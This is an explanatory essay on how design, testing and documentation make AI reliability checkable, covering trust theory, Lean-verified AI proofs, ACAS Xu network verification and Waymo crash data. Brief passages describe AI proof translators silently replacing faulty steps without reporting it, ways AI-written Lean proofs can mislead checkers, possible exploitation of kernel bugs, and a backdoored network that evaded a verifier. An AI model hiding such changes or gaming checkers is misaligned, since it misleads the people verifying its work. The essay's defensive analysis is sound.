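# How Design, Testing and Documentation Make the Reliability of AI Systems Checkable

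## What a person needs in order to check an AI system's reliability

Hospitals, law firms, software companies and car passengers depend on AI systems that they did not build and cannot see inside. Such people and organisations are relying parties. Developers tell them that a system is accurate, safe or fit for some use. The system's reliability is checkable to the extent that a relying party, or somebody acting for it, can find out whether those claims are true.

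When a program alerts a hospital doctor that a patient may be about to develop a dangerous infection, the doctor can examine the patient, order a blood test and look through the chart for the readings that might have triggered the alert. These checks cover only that patient, so the doctor still doesn't know how many of the program's earlier alerts were right, or whether the hospital runs the same release of the software that the vendor tested. The hospital could find out more by comparing a year of alerts with what happened to the patients, if it has the staff and the data. Outside researchers could do the same across several hospitals, if the hospitals and the vendor let them.

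### What "95% accurate" leaves out

Reliability is how consistently a system does its intended job, and engineers express it as a probability. *Trust & Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research* uses Birolini's definition, the probability that an item can perform a required function under given conditions for a stated time. A vendor who advertises a program as "95% accurate" has not specified the function, the conditions or the time.

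The same program can be much less reliable under different conditions. Suppose the infection program raises an alert for 95% of the patients who will fall ill and 5% of those who will not. In a hospital where 100 of 2,000 patients fall ill, it raises 95 correct alerts and 95 false ones, so half of its alerts are right. In a hospital where only 20 of 2,000 fall ill, it raises 19 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so about one in six is right. A claim of reliability therefore needs an operating domain, meaning the places, tasks, users and inputs the claim covers.

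A person checking a system's reliability also needs the number of failures and the number of trials. A program that was right in 19 of 20 cases and one that was right in 1,900 of 2,000 both score 95%, but the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 75% to nearly 100% for the first and from about 94% to 96% for the second. A system with no failures in 100 independent trials could still fail up to about 3% of the time. The period of use also matters, because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of cases. If each case has an independent 5% chance of error, the chance of getting through 20 cases without one is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%.

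Finally, a person needs to know which version of the system was tested, because developers update AI systems often. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, ties every claim of trustworthiness to a particular configuration, range of tasks and environment. Evidence for one configuration does not automatically carry over after a material change, such as new sensors, a new calibration or different behaviour by the people nearby, even if the model stays the same. The survey also warns that a high average success rate can conceal rare but severe failures.

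### Trust that follows ability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. An AI system is trustworthy if it has the properties that make relying on it reasonable. Reliability is usually the most important of these, though a hospital will also care about how the system handles patients' data. Trust and trustworthiness can exist without each other, as when a doctor distrusts an excellent program or trusts a poor one. Behaviour is also distinct from trust, because a doctor may act on an alert without trusting it if hospital rules require a response.

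The dominant account of how trust should relate to ability comes from research on older kinds of automation. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed that research and defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Too much trust leads to misuse. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits.

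Lee and See's remedy is to match trust to capability, which they call calibration. They add two concepts that matter when designing a check. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in a program's accuracy produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A doctor with high specificity might trust the infection program for adults on a general ward, distrust it for newborns, and be more careful in the week after an update. A single accuracy figure would be of little help in making these distinctions.

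Lee and See identify three kinds of information on which people base their trust in automation. Performance is what the automation does, including its record so far. Process is how it works. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the current use is one they intended. People infer one kind from another, for instance when they take a good record as evidence of a sound method. Lee and See note that trust based on only one kind tends to be fragile.

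A person's trust in a system can match its capability by luck. Suppose the doctor trusts the infection program because its screens look professional, and the program happens to be good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) allows that such trust may be appropriate without being warranted. If an update later makes the program worse but its screens look just as professional, the doctor may keep trusting it.

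*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) holds that a person always trusts an AI system to do something in particular, which the paper calls a contract. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the system if they believe it has that capability and accept the risk of being wrong; if they see no risk, they are not trusting it. Trust is warranted only if the system's capability causes it. In principle, this can be tested by measuring how much people trust the system, making the system better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of their trust was warranted, because trust that came from the interface will stay the same. The paper cites such a case, in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their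 accuracy.

This notion of a contract also changes what it means to trust that a model is correct. A program for scoring loan applicants might be right only half the time, no better than a coin flip. If a loan officer learns from an explanation that the program is usually right about one group of applicants and usually wrong about another, the officer can use it, even though its overall accuracy hasn't changed. For people who rely on a model, being able to tell when it is right is often more useful than a higher average accuracy.

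Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, accept that matching trust to trustworthiness suits well-defined problems, but they point out that it presupposes a known right answer and a stable standard for judging the system. In their example, an AI correctly recommends the shorter of two paths to a hiker, but the path has no shelter, and when a storm breaks the hiker slips and suffers a head injury. Checking the distances would not have revealed that distance was the wrong thing to ask about. The objection seems right, and it limits what a check can show. The hospital can score its alerts against whether patients developed infections, but there may be no scorable answer to whether aggressive treatment was the best course for a frail patient who wanted to go home.

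### Whether trust begins where checking stops

Philosophers disagree about whether checking supports trust or replaces it. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls risk-assessment views, a person trusts another whenever the risk of relying on them appears low, for whatever reason. Good trust then requires evidence about the other party's properties, and more evidence is better.

Much of the opposition starts from Annette Baier's 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust*, which separated trust from mere reliance. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they depended on his habits and not on his good will towards them. Trust, for Baier, means accepting that another person could harm you and being confident that they will not. On this account, people rely on alarm clocks without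 trusting them, because a clock can break but cannot betray anyone. Someone who monitors and constrains another person closely enough also no longer trusts them, since trust involves leaving the other some discretion. By this standard, a doctor who checks every alert from a program against the chart uses the program without trusting it.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued both that checking has limits and that it helps people place trust well. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, one of her BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) said that we do not need trust where we have guarantees or proofs. She also argued that guarantees are always incomplete. Auditors examine accounts and examiners mark papers, but somebody has to trust the auditors and examiners, so checking eventually rests on trust. In the same lectures, she made one of the better arguments for checking. She held that well-placed trust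 grows out of active inquiry, in which people can trace a specific claim to a specific source and test that source's honesty and reliability. She objected to floods of published information that nobody can assess.

Later writers have extended the dispute to AI. Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust* that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, and that calling it trustworthy diverts responsibility from those who develop and use it. Viehoff (2023) starts instead from the observation that ordinary speakers have no difficulty talking about trusting a map application, a robot vacuum cleaner or a phone battery.

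Ordinary speech does not settle whether a vacuum cleaner can betray its owner, and for most purposes a relying party can ignore the word. Ryan's point about responsibility is harder to dismiss. Even if the doctor has seen an excellent test result for the infection program, the doctor still assumes that the vendor also published its bad results and that the hospital's technicians installed the version the vendor tested. If either assumption is false, people are at fault, and the doctor has grounds to feel betrayed by them. Evidence can justify relying on the program, but beyond what the evidence shows, the doctor has to trust the people who built, tested and installed it. Jacovi and colleagues allow for this by using the word "contract", which they favour partly because it implies that the developer has an obligation.

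### Design, tests and documents

Much of the present agenda for checking AI goes back to a 2019 workshop in San Francisco and the report that followed, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. In it, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) observed that AI companies had published many ethics principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether the companies kept to them. They noted that airline passengers trust a manufacturer because of the laws, technologies and institutions around it, rather than its publicity about safety. They wanted AI developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" comes close to such a claim, while a promise to act in line with society's interests is much harder to test. Their proposals ranged from outside audits and the sharing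 of incident reports to secure hardware, though they conceded that some important claims cannot be verified.

The means available to a relying party fall under three headings, and they correspond roughly to Lee and See's process, performance and purpose.

AI systems can be designed to give people something to check. A program that displays the readings behind a risk score, and not only the score, lets a doctor compare those readings with the patient's chart. A legal research tool can link each statement to a passage in a judgment. In mathematics, an AI system can write its proof in a formal language, so that it can be tested by a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of a logic. How much these features help depends on the user. Jacovi and colleagues argue that exposing a system's reasoning earns warranted trust only if the user understands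 how the system reached its output and already has some idea of what good reasoning on the matter looks like. A layperson, for example, can follow every branch of a small decision tree about kidney disease and still not know whether to believe it.

Tests examine an AI system's behaviour, not its inner workings, much as patients may trust a doctor because of a long history of correct diagnoses. Some tests count failures in actual use, such as crashes or missed infections. Others use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. Records from actual use are realistic, but nobody controls which cases they include. The makers of a benchmark can choose the cases, but their choice may not resemble any real user's work. The same authors describe trust based on tests as trust in the evaluation scheme. It is justified only if the data are accurate and representative,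 conditions have not changed since the test, and a good score does imply that the system can perform as promised. A relying party who sees only the score cannot confirm any of this.

Documents record what the developer promises and what evidence it has. A model card is a short structured document on a model's intended use, test results and limits. A system card is a longer report that a developer publishes with a model or product, covering tests, risks and safeguards. An assurance case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. Regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft have long used assurance cases. How useful any of these documents is depends on how well its readers can test what it says. In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor*, O'Neill observed that evidence suitable for holding an institution to account may be useless to an ordinary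 person deciding whether to trust it. Her example was the medical consent form, which protects the hospital from liability but which many patients cannot understand.

Four questions apply to any claim that an AI system is reliable. What exactly does the developer claim, for which version of the system and in which operating domain? Who can check the claim: the user at the moment of use, the organisation that bought the system, an outside auditor, or only the developer? How much money, time, expertise and access to data does the check require? After the check, what must whoever relies on the system still take on trust, and from whom?

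## Machine-checked proofs in mathematics and in aircraft collision avoidance

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its AI systems had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999 about how long computers need to solve certain puzzles. The company released a paper and a proof in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Anthropic released its own refutation the same day, also with a Lean proof. Anyone with a suitable computer can download these proofs and recheck every step without either company's help, which outsiders usually cannot do with an AI system's output.

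The puzzle, 3-SAT, starts with a list of conditions on n on-off switches. Each condition mentions three switches, for instance "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 9 is on", and the task is to find out whether some setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying every setting takes up to 2^n attempts. The hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow states it in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is that there is a constant c greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT requires time 2^(cn). Researchers used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard too. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) cites Anthropic's count of more than 800 papers that assume it or something stronger.

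OpenAI's system found an algorithm whose running time is roughly 2 to the power of n × (log log n / √log n), ignoring constants. The factor in brackets shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for any positive constant c, which refutes the hypothesis. But the factor shrinks very slowly. It reaches about 0.02 only when the base-2 logarithm of n is about a million, which means n has more than 300,000 digits.

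Szeider worked out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm simply tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so the theorem doesn't make any program faster, though it removes an assumption from hundreds of papers. A reader told only that AI can now solve 3-SAT faster would misunderstand what the proof establishes.

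### Why nobody has to trust the AI

A person or an AI system writes a Lean proof as a series of commands. Lean's software expands these into a fully explicit proof, in which each step relies on a rule of logic, a definition or an earlier theorem. A small program, the kernel, then checks this proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as having only what it needs to build and check expressions in Lean's logic.

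The software that expands the commands is much larger than the kernel and may contain mistakes, but these do no harm as long as the kernel rejects the bad proofs that result. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), describes this software as untrusted by design in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. If the kernel works, the proof's author doesn't need to be trusted either, whether that is a famous mathematician, a careless student or an AI system that found the proof by trial and error.

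Computer scientists used this design, an untrusted producer paired with a trusted checker, long before AI systems could prove theorems. A certifying algorithm is a program that supplies evidence for each answer. A 3-SAT solver that answers "yes" can supply the switch settings, and a very simple program can confirm them in one pass through the list of conditions. A "no" is harder to certify, because no single setting demonstrates it. Modern solvers therefore write out a chain of deductions that ends in a contradiction, and a separate program checks each step.

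Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher took up the idea for LEDA, their library of algorithms, after one of their programs gave a wrong answer. The program tested whether a network can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, and it answered "no" for a network that can. Their later version returns such a drawing if the answer is "yes", and identifies a part of the network that makes one impossible if the answer is "no". Users can then check each answer without knowing whether the whole program is correct.

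Cryptographers have applied the same design to proofs that a given model produced a given output. Citations in a legal research tool are a weaker version, because a lawyer still has to judge whether the cited passage supports the statement.

### What the kernel leaves to the reader

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement. The reader has to check that this statement matches the claim in English, and that the definitions it uses mean what their names suggest. The reader also needs to know that the proof has no gaps and assumes no extra axioms, and that the kernel has no bug that would make it accept an invalid proof.

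Formal statements are easy to get wrong. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which asserts that for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the author will find out when every attempt fails. Mistakes that weaken a theorem are more dangerous, because they make it easier to prove.

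In the extreme case the theorem is empty. Here is a complete Lean theorem with its proof:

```
theorem surprise (n : Nat) (h₁ : n < 5) (h₂ : 10 < n) : n = n + 1 := by omega
```

In English, the theorem is that for every natural number n, if n is less than 5 and 10 is less than n, then n equals n + 1. The word `omega` makes Lean search for a proof by arithmetic. Lean finds one because the two hypotheses together imply that 10 is less than 5, and in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, and the theorem is true, but no number satisfies its hypotheses.

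A contradiction within one line is easy to see, but contradictory hypotheses can also be far apart. Suppose that a theorem assumes that a program reads each symbol of a non-empty input twice, one symbol per step, while a definition two hundred lines earlier limits every program to as many steps as the input has symbols. No program can meet both conditions, so an author could prove that all such programs solve 3-SAT, or that none do. A good defence is to ask for an example that provably meets all the hypotheses, since none exists for contradictory hypotheses like those of `surprise`.

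The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis claims that a fast algorithm exists, so the more likely danger is a bad definition. If the formal definition of a computer allowed an unrealistic amount of work in one step, a fast algorithm would be easy to find but would not refute the hypothesis. Both companies' Lean proofs count steps on a theoretical machine, while their papers give running times for a model of an ordinary computer. According to Novaknown, a volunteer named Carlos Toledo pointed out on the day of the announcement that the link between the two models was informal. On November 6 he reported checks that connect them for both companies, though some of the connecting steps are still in prose.

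People tend to leave out steps like this one because they look too obvious to write down. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow discusses a well-known proof that fits in a single formula and relies on a computer being able to quickly combine a list of yes-or-no results with "or". He did not mention that step when he presented the proof a year earlier, yet formalising it in Lean for a theoretical machine is very complicated.

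OpenAI's Lean proof also has a weaker running-time bound than its paper. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) compares the two and reports that the Lean version has (log log n)² where the paper has log log n. The weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis, because its factor also shrinks to zero, but the kernel has not checked the paper's exact bound. Szeider examined OpenAI's formal statement within a day of the announcement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker bound. Anthropic's Lean file covers its main theorem, but according to Novaknown, AI models compared that file with the paper. Anthropic writes in its notes that no machine can confirm the match, and that it kept the file with the statement short so that a reader could.

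### Misstated theorems

Mismatches between papers and their Lean code are fairly common. OpenAI had published a batch of more than 700 mathematics papers earlier in October, and Xena Project looked at the 290 theorems in it that came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never promised more than some Lean code with each paper, but a reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main result whenever code was included would have been wrong about one time in eight. The code was still worth having, since a sign error led to the retraction of three papers in the batch, none of which came with Lean code.

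Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a much smaller audit that found a higher rate. It covered the 26 Lean files behind the pages of a website written by AI models. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements in the site's English text claimed more than the files prove, and kernels don't check English. This was one website's audit of itself, so the rate may not hold elsewhere.

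A Lean proof may establish a theorem without supporting the argument in the paper. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) records that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026 and formalised its results in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI system translating a written proof into Lean succeeds when the kernel accepts the result, so it can repair or replace a faulty step without reporting the change. The theorem is still true if the formal statement is right, but after such a change the Lean file is not evidence that the printed argument works, which matters to mathematicians who want to reuse that argument.

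The same paper proves that faithfully translating ambiguous mathematical text is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result covers all possible texts, so a specialist can still compare one short statement with one Lean file, but the comparison can take a lot of work. Xena Project mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that an AI system proved the theorem from them, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false. The proof is reassuring about errors like the one in the Fermat example, but less so about errors that make a theorem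 easier to prove.

### Gaps, axioms and bugs in the checker

Software can find most of the other problems. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and records each `sorry` as an axiom. Authors can also declare their own axioms, including false ones. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on. An ordinary proof uses at most three standard axioms, and any others on the list need an explanation.

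The same guide distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead, and it treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For these it recommends a tool called Comparator. The reader writes the theorem's statement in a separate file and has to state it correctly. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox, and checks that it proves the reader's statement and not a similar-looking one.

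Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* shows which tricks each of these defences catches. Its seven tiny Lean files all build successfully, though five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Listing the axioms exposes two of the tricks, and replaying the proof through the kernel exposes another. Three more rely on misleading definitions and pass every automatic check, including a second kernel, so only a person who reads the definitions will catch them.

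The kernel is also software, and in July 2026 a serious bug was found in it. With AI assistance, Ramana Kumar had produced and published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura explains that the kernel failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition, which let the proof derive a contradiction. Three days after Kumar published the proof, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short derivation of "false" and reported it, and Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour.

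People who want more assurance than one kernel provides can run a proof through nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. A week-old version of nanoda also accepted the Collatz proof, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. Only users with an up-to-date copy would have caught the invalid proof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to.

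Lean's developers responded with more checkers. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that a single command now rechecks a proof with the official kernel and four others. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent, meaning that it will never accept a proof of a contradiction. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that standard set theory is consistent. O'Neill's point that somebody has to trust the auditors therefore still holds, but here people need to trust only a few small programs that anyone may inspect.

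These tools had a major test in November 2026, when an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared. On the day of the announcement, Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled, that the five main theorems used only the standard axioms, and that nanoda and con-leche accepted the whole proof. Nanoda took less than half an hour. Not every reader can repeat such a check. When Anthropic asked Xena Project's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most people will rely on someone else's report that the kernel accepted a proof, though they can choose among reports from several people who have no stake in the result.

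### Checking a proof without understanding it

A person can check a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a difficult manuscript as a new graduate student, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof, and he had none. A kernel likewise checks only whether the steps are valid. Its result does not show why the theorem is true or which parts of the argument might help with another problem.

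Understanding the refutation has taken longer than checking it. OpenAI recruited Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, to study it, and he brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. Novaknown reports that the first version was close to unreadable and that a team spent ten days rewriting it. By late November the three had not yet published a report. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within two days, accepting a somewhat slower algorithm for the sake of clarity. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described a simpler refutation a month after the announcement.

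STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, as its program committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). Authors may still use AI, but each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and the conference publishes all submissions with their authors' names. A video is poor evidence that a proof is correct, but it shows whether at least one person can explain it. Somebody who wants to adapt the method to a new problem needs such a person, although a relying party who only needs the theorem to be true does not.

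### Proving a property of a neural network

In all these cases the AI system produces a proof, and nobody needs to prove anything about the system itself. But people who rely on an AI system would often prefer a guarantee about how it behaves, which mathematicians and engineers can provide for some small neural networks.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers stored the right advice for each situation in a table of about two gigabytes. That is a lot for an aircraft's computer, so researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate an early version of the table in about three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles describing its position and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and four for weak and strong turns to the left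 and right. The system issues the advice with the lowest score.

A property of such a network has the form "for all inputs in this region, the output satisfies this condition". For example, one property requires that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score whenever the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching, with both aircraft flying fast. Tests cannot establish this, because the region contains infinitely many inputs. Even a grid of 100 values for each of the five numbers has ten billion points and leaves the inputs between them untested.

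A proof is possible because these networks consist of simple units called ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged (the unit is "on") and turns a negative number into zero (the unit is "off"). With each unit fixed as on or off, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can check whether that formula ever breaks a linear condition.

A network with a single input x between 0 and 1 shows how this works. One unit computes max(0, 2x − 1), another computes max(0, 1 − 2x), and the output y is their sum. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1. Each unit can reach 1, so adding their separate maximums proves only that y is at most 2. Splitting the inputs into two cases gives the tighter bound. If x is at least 0.5, the second unit gives zero and y = 2x − 1, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0.5, the first unit gives zero and y = 1 − 2x, which is also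 at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, so there could be up to 2^300 cases. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, a solver built to avoid going through them all. It first treats each unit's input and output as separate quantities and searches for values that would violate the property. If these values break the rule linking a unit's input to its output, the solver adjusts them. It splits a unit into its "on" and "off" cases only when repeated adjustments fail. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no violation exists and the property is proved. Otherwise, the solver returns an input that violates the property.

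Katz and colleagues proved the property about the approaching aircraft for all 42 networks they checked. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks checked for this property. Some proofs were slow, and one took about 50 hours for a single network.

Solvers have become much faster since then. They now calculate bounds for every unit first, which shows that many units are always on or always off, and then split only the rest. They often run on graphics processors. VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for these tools, has used a set of 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks with a limit of about two minutes each, and the best solvers answer all or nearly all of them. The solver α,β-CROWN, which won every year from 2021 to 2025, can handle some image classifiers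 with millions of parameters. But the questions about these larger networks are narrower, typically whether any tiny change to the pixels of one photograph would change the network's answer.

### Rounding errors and run-time monitors

Many of these proofs treat the network as if it calculated exactly, but computers round. In a common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 comes out as 100,000,000, because the format cannot store the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, though the right answer is 1. If the computer does the subtraction first, it gets 1. A network adds up thousands of numbers, and different chips may add them in a different order, so the deployed network can give an answer that the proof ruled out.

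Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2021 that this is a practical problem. They took networks that a solver had verified as robust to small changes in an image, and exploited rounding errors to find small changes that altered the answer. The same year, Dániel Zombori and colleagues built a network with a hidden backdoor that a leading solver missed because of how it rounded. A solver can guard against this by widening its bounds to allow for every possible rounding error, though this makes proofs harder to find. Rounding can also cause errors in the solver's own calculations. The developers of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, have therefore made it write out a proof that a much simpler program can check with exact arithmetic, so users need not trust the solver itself.

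Even a correct proof about a network covers only part of what happens in flight. The ACAS Xu properties concern one piece of advice at one moment, while a collision depends on a sequence of advice and on how both aircraft move. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran studied whole encounters in 2022. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows all advice instantly, and another aircraft that flies in a straight line. Even so, they found cases in which the early prototype networks led to a collision. Researchers had spent five years proving properties of these networks, but most of those properties did not address whether the system prevents collisions.

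Engineers therefore often add a run-time monitor, a simple program that watches the system and hands control to a backup when something looks wrong. A monitor can check whether a proof covers the current input, or whether a proposed turn would bring two aircraft too close together. For ACAS Xu, Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed in 2021 to use the networks only where a proof shows that their advice agrees with the original table, and to keep the relevant part of the table for all other situations. This again pairs a complicated component that nobody fully trusts with a small one that people can check. It works only if the monitor reacts in time and the backup is safe. Simply stopping, for example, is not a safe backup for a car on a motorway.

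A machine-checked proof requires someone to write down exactly what the system should do. This was unusually easy for the designers of ACAS Xu, because its inputs were a handful of physical measurements and they already had a table of the right answers. People who work on image classifiers have no formula for which sets of pixels show a pedestrian, so they prove instead that small changes to an image leave the answer the same. This can be true even of a network that is consistently wrong. The hospital's infection alarm also lacks an exact definition of the right answer. If doctors could use the numbers in a patient's chart to define exactly who is about to fall ill, the hospital could program that definition directly and would not need a model that learned from past cases.

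## Waymo's driverless cars: checking reliability from the crash record

Crash counts give evidence of how safely a car drives, even though nobody can write an exact definition of safe driving and prove that a car always meets it. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis without human drivers in several American cities. Passengers rely on these cars to be safe, and so do the pedestrians, cyclists and drivers around them, who had no say in it. Waymo claims that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would be over the same distance in the same places. It publishes enough data for outsiders to test much of that claim.

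### What Waymo publishes

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On a web page called the Safety Impact Data Hub, Waymo compares the crashes on those miles with estimates for human drivers. Anyone can download the data behind the comparison, including the miles in each area, a list of crashes, and a grid of where the cars drove.

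Each crash on the list has a federal report number, which readers can use to look up the company's own account of the crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, issued a Standing General Order in 2021 that requires companies to report crashes involving their automated vehicles. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces the report of a crash in Tempe, near Phoenix, in September 2025. A Waymo car was slowing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian at the entrance when a motorcycle hit its rear left corner.

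The main result takes only a calculator to reproduce. Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, and its estimate for human drivers is 3.77. Over 271.3 million miles:

- human drivers would have had 3.77 × 271.3, or about 1,023 such crashes
- Waymo's cars had 0.67 × 271.3, or about 182
- the difference is 841 crashes, or 82% fewer.

With 182 crashes, chance adds little uncertainty to the estimated reduction. The usual 95% interval around that count runs from about 157 to 210, which puts the reduction between 79% and 85% if the human rate is right. The human rate is much harder to establish than the number of Waymo's crashes.

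Publishing the list also lets readers find Waymo's mistakes. In its release notes, Waymo (2025) disclosed that an earlier version of the crash list had wrongly marked eight injury crashes as having no reported injury. The rates on the web page were correct, so anyone who recounted the list would have found that the two didn't match.

### Which human drivers to compare with

The human rate comes from police reports, but NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo corrects for this by scaling up the police count, in effect dividing it by 0.68. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would shrink from 82% to 74%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo concedes that it may not fit each city. Crashes in which an airbag went off are a useful second comparison because Waymo finds 82% fewer of them without making this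 correction.

Waymo also leaves freeways out of both sides of the comparison and adjusts the human rate for where in each city its cars drive. To see why the adjustment matters, suppose human drivers have 1 crash per million miles in a city's quiet district and 5 in its busy one. If people do 80% of their driving in the quiet district, their citywide rate is 1.8. If a taxi company does 80% of its driving in the busy district, human drivers covering the same miles would have a rate of 4.2. With an actual rate of 2, the company's cars would look slightly worse than the citywide average, though they crash less than half as often as people on the same streets.

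This adjustment makes a large difference in San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71, more than three times the rate in Phoenix. An earlier version of the page gave 7.91. The figure probably fell in part because the service has since spread to less crowded parts of the Bay Area. The adjustment seems reasonable, but an outsider needs the grid data and some statistical training to check it.

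Waymo counts each of its cars that is in a crash, so the human rate used for comparison must also count vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but these involved 3.3 vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing Waymo's rate with the 1.9 figure would make human drivers look about 1.7 times as safe as they are.

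Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its car. Police data follow the same rule, so it is fair, but it leaves out some harm that a car may have helped to cause. *Understanding AI's Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos (2026)* describes an example from October 2025. After a routing error, a Waymo car that was not cleared for freeways drove onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right lane. Two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The comparison omits this crash both because it happened on a freeway and because nobody hit the Waymo.

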